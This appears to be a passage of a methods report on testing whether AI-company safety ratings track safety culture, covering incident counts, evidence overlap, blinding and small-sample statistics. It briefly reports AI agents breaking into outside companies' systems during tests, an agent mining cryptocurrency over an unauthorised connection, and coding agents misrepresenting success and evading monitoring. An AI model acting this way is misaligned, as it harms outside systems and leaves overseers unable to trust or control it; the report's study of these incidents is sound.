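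Between July and September 2026, incidents came to light in which AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google acted against real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, reported two sets of disclosures from one day in August. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) covered the Meta incident, and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) covered Google's.

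These four companies are the top four in the index. If a researcher scores each of them 1 for having had such an incident and the other five 0, assuming nothing similar happened there, the incident scores correlate with the index scores at about 0.89. Taken literally, this correlation would mean that a company with a better safety grade is much more likely to have an AI agent break into someone else's computers.

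### Why incident counts mislead

It would be a mistake to conclude that the index is upside down. The number of incidents that outsiders can count is roughly

incidents counted = exposure × incident rate × share disclosed.

Exposure means how many chances there were for something to go wrong, such as the number of test runs or hours of use. Only the incident rate depends much on how careful a company is, but outsiders see only the final count. The table shows how this can reverse the ranking of two invented companies.

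| | Open, careful company | Secretive, careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity test runs | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Incidents per 1,000 runs | 0.5 | 2 |
| Incidents that happen | 5 | 2 |
| Share disclosed | 100% | 50% |
| Incidents that outsiders count | 5 | 1 |

The careless company is four times as dangerous per run, but the careful one has five times as many known incidents. Dividing known incidents by the number of runs gives 0.5 per 1,000 for the careful company and 1 per 1,000 for the careless one. This puts them in the right order but makes the careless company look only twice as dangerous as the careful one, instead of four times.

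Companies differ a lot in how much outside testing their models get, and testers can find problems only in the models they test. OpenAI listed the UK and US governments' testers and at least three private ones for GPT-5.5. Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing before release, and the institute found no public mention of any at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes a British safety evaluation that found agents taking unauthorised actions online. The agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both given the British testers early access to earlier models.

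The number of users also affects how many incidents get reported. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of AI agents misbehaving, mostly from places where programmers complain, and labels them as reports rather than verified events. The collection is useful for learning what goes wrong, but counting its reports, like counting lawsuits, makes popular products look worse.

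*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) avoids this problem by starting with sessions instead of complaints. Of 8,600 real coding agent sessions, about 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. Rates like these could be compared between companies if each had enough sessions and their users gave the agents similar work.

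Disclosure is the hardest part to correct for. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its servers five days before OpenAI confirmed its involvement, so OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret. Alibaba had more choice about whether to disclose its incident. Its researchers reported in a paper that one of their agents had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer during training and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Outsiders might never have known otherwise. The index's reviewers gave Alibaba credit for how it dealt with the incident, but a simple count of incidents would only penalise it for publishing.

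Reputation can also affect which later events get reported. Journalists may look harder for incidents at a company they already distrust, and readers may be quicker to send tips about it. A culture measure compiled from old news reports would then predict new ones quite well, even if it did not reflect the company's conduct.

### What a fair prediction would specify

Researchers can prevent much of this by writing down the details before the period starts.

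| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | An AI agent gains access to a real system outside its test without permission; attacks by hackers on the company don't count |
| Time window | Incidents that happen in 2027 and become known by June 30, 2028 |
| Exposure | Incidents per 10,000 test runs in which the agent has hacking tools |
| Disclosure rule | Count only incidents that an outside tester, an affected organisation or a regulator could have reported without the company's consent |
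| Missing data | A company that won't provide its number of test runs has no score, not a score of zero |

The outcome needs a strict definition because "safety incident" can cover very different events. The index's incidents indicator includes harmful images that Grok generated and hackers' theft of Mistral's source code. Both are serious, but predicting both with one score would require a very broad theory of safety culture.

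The time window has to allow for late disclosure. If researchers stopped counting on the last day of 2027, a company that took eight months to admit an incident would look better than one that took a week.

They should also say in advance which result would count against the measure. For example, they could predict that the company with the better culture score will have the lower incident rate in at least 70% of company pairs, and treat anything below 50% as a failure. Without such a commitment, they could explain away almost any result.

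Nobody seems to have published a prediction like this before the summer incidents. The index scores and SaferAI's culture scores were already fixed, but the definition of the outcome was not. Anyone who defines the outcome now already knows which companies had incidents and could, even unintentionally, choose a definition that favours the measure they prefer. The summer's events are more useful as practice for a real attempt in 2027, for example to find out whether companies will share how many test runs they did.

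It would also help to measure an outcome closer to culture, such as how a company responds when an outsider reports a problem. How often agents escape depends heavily on how capable they are, and the most capable agents come from the companies at the top of the index. A company's response to a report depends more on its people. Researchers could record whether the company acknowledged the report within a week, fixed the cause within 90 days, and avoided the same failure over the following year. They would count each report as one unit of exposure, so a company wouldn't look worse just because it received more of them. Outside testers could supply many of the reports themselves, and would know about those even if the company didn't disclose them.

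## How can one tell whether a new source is independent?

No test can prove that two sources are independent, because they might share something nobody has thought to look for. But researchers can look for the most likely connections, remove them one at a time, and check whether the sources still agree. The easiest tests need only the scores and the evidence behind them, so it makes sense to start with those.

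Suppose a researcher has built a culture measure from 15 pieces of evidence about each company and wants to check it against a safety rating that uses 20.

### Trace each item back to the event

Different citations can rest on the same evidence. The rating might cite a newspaper article and the culture measure a podcast, although both describe the same letter from three former employees. Two raters can also cite one long article for different facts, so a shared citation doesn't always mean shared evidence.

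For each item, the researcher should record what happened, who first reported it, how that person knew, and when it became public. Two items that trace back to the same event and the same informant count as one piece of evidence. If a company and an employee it dismissed both describe the dismissal, the event is the same but the accounts can be wrong in different ways, so it helps to record which account each scorer relied on.

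Zhu (2026) traced the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers this way in *Silent Revision*. Zhu compiled the list of versions from the developers' own pages, their announcements and the Internet Archive, and used other people's trackers to find candidate versions but never as the only evidence. Zhu also stored a hash of every file, a string of characters computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits the text.

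Developers replaced nine files with changed text while keeping the same web address or version label, so two raters could cite the same version of a framework and have read different commitments. Companies' own accounts of their changes are also unreliable. Of the changes that affected what a commitment required, 64% were missing from these accounts or described too vaguely for a reader to tell what had changed. The figure was 70% for changes that weakened a commitment and 52% for those that strengthened one, so raters who rely on these accounts will tend to err in the companies' favour.

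If both measures trace back to the same events, they aren't independent on those points, and the researcher can say so without statistics. Finding no overlap suggests independence less conclusively, because a scorer's general impression of a company can influence a score without appearing in any footnote. Some original documents are also unavailable. Zhu could not retrieve three known versions of the frameworks, and Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier texts of a companion document, so readers can see its list of changes but can't check the list against those texts.

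### Count the overlap, then weigh it

Suppose the tracing shows that nine items appear in both measures. Together the measures use 20 + 15 − 9 = 26 different items, so the overlap is 9/26, or 35%.

Medical researchers do the same calculation when several literature reviews include some of the same studies. Lunny, Pieper and colleagues (2021), in *Managing overlap of primary study results across systematic reviews*, warn that using one study's result several times overstates the sample size. *Impact of matrix-construction assumptions on quantitative overlap assessment in overviews* explains that confidence intervals then become narrower even though the evidence is no stronger. Similarly, if a researcher averaged two equally precise safety scores as if their errors were unrelated, the reported margin of error would be 29% smaller than for one score, even if the second score was a copy of the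 first.

*Weighted corrected covered area (wCCA)* (Ying, Bougioukas and colleagues, 2025) gives a guideline that counts an overlap above 15% as very high. An overlap of 35% is more than double that threshold, but the guideline is for reviews that typically address different questions about a topic. Two measures of safety at the same companies would naturally share more evidence.

A simple count also gives every item equal weight. Ying and colleagues instead weight each study by the square root of its sample size. In one of their examples, a review of six zinc trials and a review of 14 iron trials share one trial. The simple overlap is 5.3%, whatever the size of that trial. The weighted overlap is 6.6% with the trial's actual sample size of 836, but would be 3.2% with a sample of 183 and 11.5% with 2,836.

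Sources can also share only part of their evidence. Two reviews of garlic and related vegetables had three studies in common but shared only the control groups, which reduced the overlap from 12% to 3.8%. Similarly, two safety scores might cover the same event but rely on different witnesses.

Evidence about a company usually has no sample size, so the researcher would have to weight each item by how much a score changes when scorers leave it out. By simple count, the nine shared items give an overlap of 35%. Suppose they are minor policy details that account for 10% of each score. If each score has a total weight of 1 and the shared part counts once, the weighted overlap is 0.1/1.9, or about 5%. If the nine items instead include well-known scandals and account for 80% of each score, the weighted overlap is 0.8/1.2, or 67%.

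An item's influence on the ratings is easy to work out for SaferAI's study, which publishes the weights of its 65 criteria. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index choose their own weights, so measuring an item's influence would require them to regrade the companies without it. Asking them which items mattered most would be quicker but less reliable, because people are often wrong about what influenced them.

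The overlap also depends on how finely the researcher divides the evidence. A resignation, the open letter that followed and the company's apology could count as three items or one. Zhu had a similar problem with commitments, and recalculated the results using whole sections of the frameworks as the unit. A researcher could likewise measure overlap by item and by event, and report both figures.

### Rescore without the shared items

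The researcher can then remove the nine shared items from both measures, have new scorers rate the companies, and recalculate the correlation. The original scorers should not do the rating because they can't forget the items they have read.

Removing the shared items will probably lower the correlation even if they did not inflate it, because scores based on less evidence are less precise. Suppose two measures with 20 and 15 items correlate at 0.73, and each has a reliability of 0.80, where 1 would mean no random error. Cutting them to 11 and 6 items would by itself lower the correlation to about 0.59. A drop of that size is therefore weak evidence of circularity, but a drop to 0.2 would suggest that the shared items produced most of the agreement.

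That still wouldn't make the scores wrong. The nine items might be the best evidence in either file, such as sworn testimony, and the rest might add little. The researcher would next need to check those items, for example by asking the people involved what happened. If the correlation remains without the nine items, the agreement doesn't depend on them, though both sets of scorers may still be influenced by the company's reputation.

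A rough version of this test is possible with published figures. The AI Safety Index's safety frameworks domain borrows from SaferAI, so anyone comparing the two ratings should try leaving it out. Averaging the other five domain grades leaves Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the same order as before, so the borrowed domain alone doesn't explain why the two ratings agree on that order. But some reviewers may have graded several domains, and may have had SaferAI's evidence in mind throughout.

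### Change the source

Another test is to answer the same question using different evidence. Ideally, three comparable teams would score every company's culture, one using only published policies, one using only news reports and one using only staff interviews. If the policy and interview teams ranked the companies in the same order, misleading policies would be an unlikely explanation, because the interviews would have to be misleading in the same way. If the safety rating agreed only with the news team's scores, it would probably depend heavily on the news. The teams would still have to trace their evidence to its original source, since a news report may just repeat a company's policy.

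Nobody seems to have done this for AI companies. The closest available comparison is between SaferAI's study, which uses only published frameworks, and the AI Safety Index, which uses frameworks and much other evidence. The table lists the five companies that appear in both, with the index's summer 2026 results.

| Company | SaferAI overall | Index overall | SaferAI governance | Index governance |
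|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 | 49% | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 | 35% | C |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 | 15% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.01 | 11% | C− |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 | 16% | F |

A rank correlation compares the order of the companies and ignores the size of the gaps between them. Between SaferAI's ratings and the index, it is 0.90 for the overall scores, where only Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. It is 0.60 for governance, which includes culture, because SaferAI puts xAI third and Google DeepMind last, while the index puts Google DeepMind third and xAI last.

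Five companies are too few to show that the two ratings agree about safety in general but less about governance, where a company's documents and conduct can easily differ. They can be ranked in 120 orders, all equally likely if the two ratings were unrelated. There would then be a 4% chance (5 orders) of a rank correlation of at least 0.90 and an 18% chance (21 orders) of at least 0.60. Leaving out one company changes the governance correlation to either 0.20 or 0.80, depending on the company.

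The ratings also come from different dates. SaferAI scored a version of Anthropic's framework from May 2025, while the summer index used evidence up to June 2026. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition is closer in time to SaferAI's study, and it still placed xAI slightly ahead of Meta. With the December results, the overall rank correlation falls to 0.70 and the governance correlation rises to about 0.67, leaving almost no difference between them.

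*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* attributes the differences to SaferAI looking at explicit commitments while other raters looked at more. Meta's framework makes clearer commitments to model risks and to monitor AI systems after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Meta scored one percentage point higher than Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The study concludes that the ratings "complement rather than contradict each other" because they measure different dimensions of safety practice.

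That is plausible, but it makes the comparison a weaker test of how well either rating tracks culture. The sources also still overlap, because the index's reviewers had the frameworks too.

SaferAI's first ratings, from 2024, used all publicly available documents, including research papers. Comparing them with the later study, in which the same organisation used a different source, could help show how the choice of source affects scores. But companies have revised their frameworks since then, so some scores would have changed even with the same source.

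### Hide the companies' names

Scorers who know which company they are judging may mark it up or down because of its reputation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a precaution against this in a simulation of AI companies that uses a language model for planning. The simulated companies have names such as Orion Labs and Apex AI, so that the model's plans don't reflect its training data about OpenAI and Anthropic.

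Researchers could do something similar with human scorers. An assistant would replace the names of companies, products and executives in each evidence file. Half the scorers would get these masked files and half the originals. If OpenAI scored much lower when scorers could see its name, its reputation would be the likely reason. If the scores were about the same, either reputation had little effect or the scorers recognised the company anyway.

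Scorers may recognize the companies, which is a serious problem when there are only nine and most are famous. Even the simulation's brief profiles describe one company as having the largest computing resources, one as leading on safety and one as open-source. Someone who follows the industry could probably guess which is which. Real files contain many more clues. A framework that refers to "Critical Capability Levels" is Google DeepMind's, and an account of AI agents breaking into Hugging Face must be about OpenAI. Removing all such details would leave scorers with little evidence to score.

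Researchers can at least measure how often masking fails by asking the scorers to match the nine files to the nine companies. Someone guessing at random would get one right on average, and four or more only about 2% of the time, so masking has effectively failed for a scorer who gets seven right.

It may help to recruit scorers from nuclear power or aviation who don't follow AI news. Researchers could also give each scorer only one item from each company, because one item contains fewer clues than a whole file and leaves less room for a halo effect.

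Researchers could test this more directly by writing a whistleblowing policy and telling one group of scorers that it came from Anthropic and another that it came from xAI. If the groups were large and randomly assigned, any clear difference in their scores would have to come from the name. The researchers would need to tell the scorers the truth afterwards.

But masking removes only the influence of the name. It doesn't correct a news report that gives the wrong reason for a group of resignations.

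### Adjust for public attention

Researchers can also measure a company's public image and remove its influence statistically. The usual tool is a partial correlation, which is the correlation between two scores after subtracting from each the part that a third variable predicts.

Suppose the researcher measures public attention by counting favourable news stories about each company and subtracting unfavourable ones. The safety rating and the culture measure correlate at 0.73, and each correlates at 0.8 with this count. Because both scores have the same correlation with attention, the formula is simply

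(0.73 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.09 / 0.36 = 0.25.

Most of the agreement therefore disappears. This is the right conclusion if the news coverage has nothing to do with culture, as in the misleading world of the earlier model. In that case, the remaining 0.25 comes from culture.

Adjusting for news coverage can remove real evidence, because a poor culture may itself cause bad press. The same objection applies to removing the halo of profits from reputation ratings. Suppose both scores have a validity of 0.85 and unrelated errors, and news coverage correlates with culture at 0.94. Each score then correlates with the coverage at 0.8, the two scores correlate at 0.72, and their partial correlation is 0.23. That is almost the same result as before, although both scores now measure culture well.

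The partial correlation can't distinguish these cases. Researchers would need to know why some companies get better press than others. They could adjust only for causes of attention that have little to do with culture, such as whether a company is based in an English-speaking country or has a chief executive who was already famous.

An adjustment can also remove too little. A count of news stories is a rough measure of public attention and misses what people say on podcasts or at conferences. If the count correlated at only 0.84 with actual public attention, the partial correlation in the misleading world would be about 0.51, and the scores would seem to share far more real information than they do.

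### What nine companies can't settle

With nine companies, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.29 to 0.96, so the true relationship could be weak or almost perfect. The partial correlation of 0.25 is even less certain, with an interval of about −0.55 to 0.81. A researcher who sees the correlation drop after an adjustment, or after removing shared items, therefore often can't tell how much of the drop is real. Raising the lower limit for a correlation of 0.8 to 0.7 would take about 75 companies, far more than there are at the frontier.

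Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the usual formula assumes that each company is a separate case. The three Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index share a regulatory environment that affected their grades, so they provide less information than three unrelated companies would.

Some methods avoid the formula by counting possible arrangements, as in the calculation with 120 orders. Zhu used one to test whether a company's account of its changes left out less when it listed them individually than when it described them in prose. The test compared only eight pairs of framework versions, three with prose accounts and five with lists, which can be divided this way in 56 ways. The two groups differed by eight percentage points, which could easily have been chance. Counting arrangements accounts for the small sample, but it can't make up for the missing companies.

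### Models that allow for correlated errors

A researcher with three measures can try to estimate the validity of each from how well they agree. If their errors are unrelated, the square of the rating's validity is

corr(rating, culture measure) × corr(rating, staff survey) / corr(culture measure, staff survey).

The formula can be badly wrong if the errors are related. In the misleading world, the rating and the outside culture measure correlate at 0.73, and each correlates at about 0.26 with a good staff survey. The formula gives the rating and the culture measure a validity of 0.85 and the survey 0.30, but the true values are the other way round.

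The researcher could allow the rating and the culture measure to share errors, but would then have four unknown numbers and only three correlations to estimate them from. The table shows three of the many solutions that fit the correlations equally well.

| Part of the 0.73 assumed to come from shared errors | Validity of the rating and the culture measure | Validity of the staff survey |
|---|---|---|
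| 0 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

More companies would make the three correlations more precise but wouldn't help the researcher choose a row. A fourth measure would provide six correlations, but the researcher would then have ten unknowns to estimate, four validities and six possible links between errors. The researcher could get an answer by assuming that most of those links are zero, but that would assume the independence the study was supposed to test.

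Medical researchers have the same difficulty. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues suggest further research into whether each type of model suits particular cases. In *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, Menten and Lesaffre (2015) note that a model with unrestricted links between tests is hard to estimate, especially with many tests. They suggest starting with a simplified version and relaxing its assumptions to see what changes. The equivalent for AI companies would be to publish every row of the table instead of just the most favorable one.

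Menten and Lesaffre also stress that these models assume all the tests detect the same disease. That is doubtful here, because a safety rating covers watermarks and military contracts as well as culture. The small number of companies is another obstacle. Three yes-or-no tests can produce eight patterns of results. Menten and Lesaffre's invented example has more than 200 people to spread over those patterns, while nine AI companies would average about one per pattern.

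The method can reduce the number of unknowns by using prior knowledge of how accurate the reference tests are. Nobody yet has such knowledge for AI safety ratings.

### More observations from the same companies

Researchers who can't find more companies could measure the same ones repeatedly, but this adds less information than it seems to. Across the eight companies in both the December 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the AI Safety Index, the scores correlate at about 0.96. Four editions covering nine companies would produce 36 scores, but if every pair of editions were that similar, those scores would provide little more information about differences between companies than the nine from a single edition.

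Repeating the same method can also repeat its mistakes. Zhu had an AI model classify changes to companies' commitments, then ran the classification three more times with the same type of model and the same instructions. Those three runs agreed at 0.90 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement, on whether a commitment had become stronger, weaker or something else. But they could all have misclassified the same changes. Zhu acknowledges that no second person coded the changes independently.

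Repeated measurement is more useful for studying changes within a company. Between the two editions, Meta's score rose by 0.22 and xAI's fell by 0.52. If staff surveys had also improved at Meta and worsened at xAI over those months, the companies' size and long-standing reputations couldn't explain the match, because those would have stayed about the same, but recent news still could. The scores can also change for reasons unrelated to safety, such as xAI skipping the company survey that summer and the Future of Life Institute adding two indicators.

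Unannounced changes to frameworks can show which sources scorers use. When a company quietly weakens a commitment, its document changes but its public image stays the same. Scorers who read the new text should lower the score straight away. If they lower it only after a journalist reports the change, they are relying on the press, even if they describe their method differently.

Researchers could also compare teams within each company rather than across companies. Suppose ten teams at each of nine companies take a staff survey, and the researchers record how often each team fixes reported safety problems within 30 days. If a company's public image affects all its teams equally, it can't explain why one team does better than another.

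With 90 teams, a correlation of 0.3 would have a 95% interval of about 0.09 to 0.49, enough to conclude that a relationship probably exists. The teams would need to do reasonably similar work, because a problem in a chatbot's wording is easier to fix in 30 days than a weakness in the company's security. They would also need to be large enough to keep individual answers anonymous, and the companies would have to provide the records.

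This comparison would test whether the survey can distinguish between teams, but not whether it can rank companies. Teams may differ mostly because of their managers, while boards and chief executives may account for differences between companies. A survey that correctly identified the best-run teams at OpenAI could still rank OpenAI wrongly among the nine companies.
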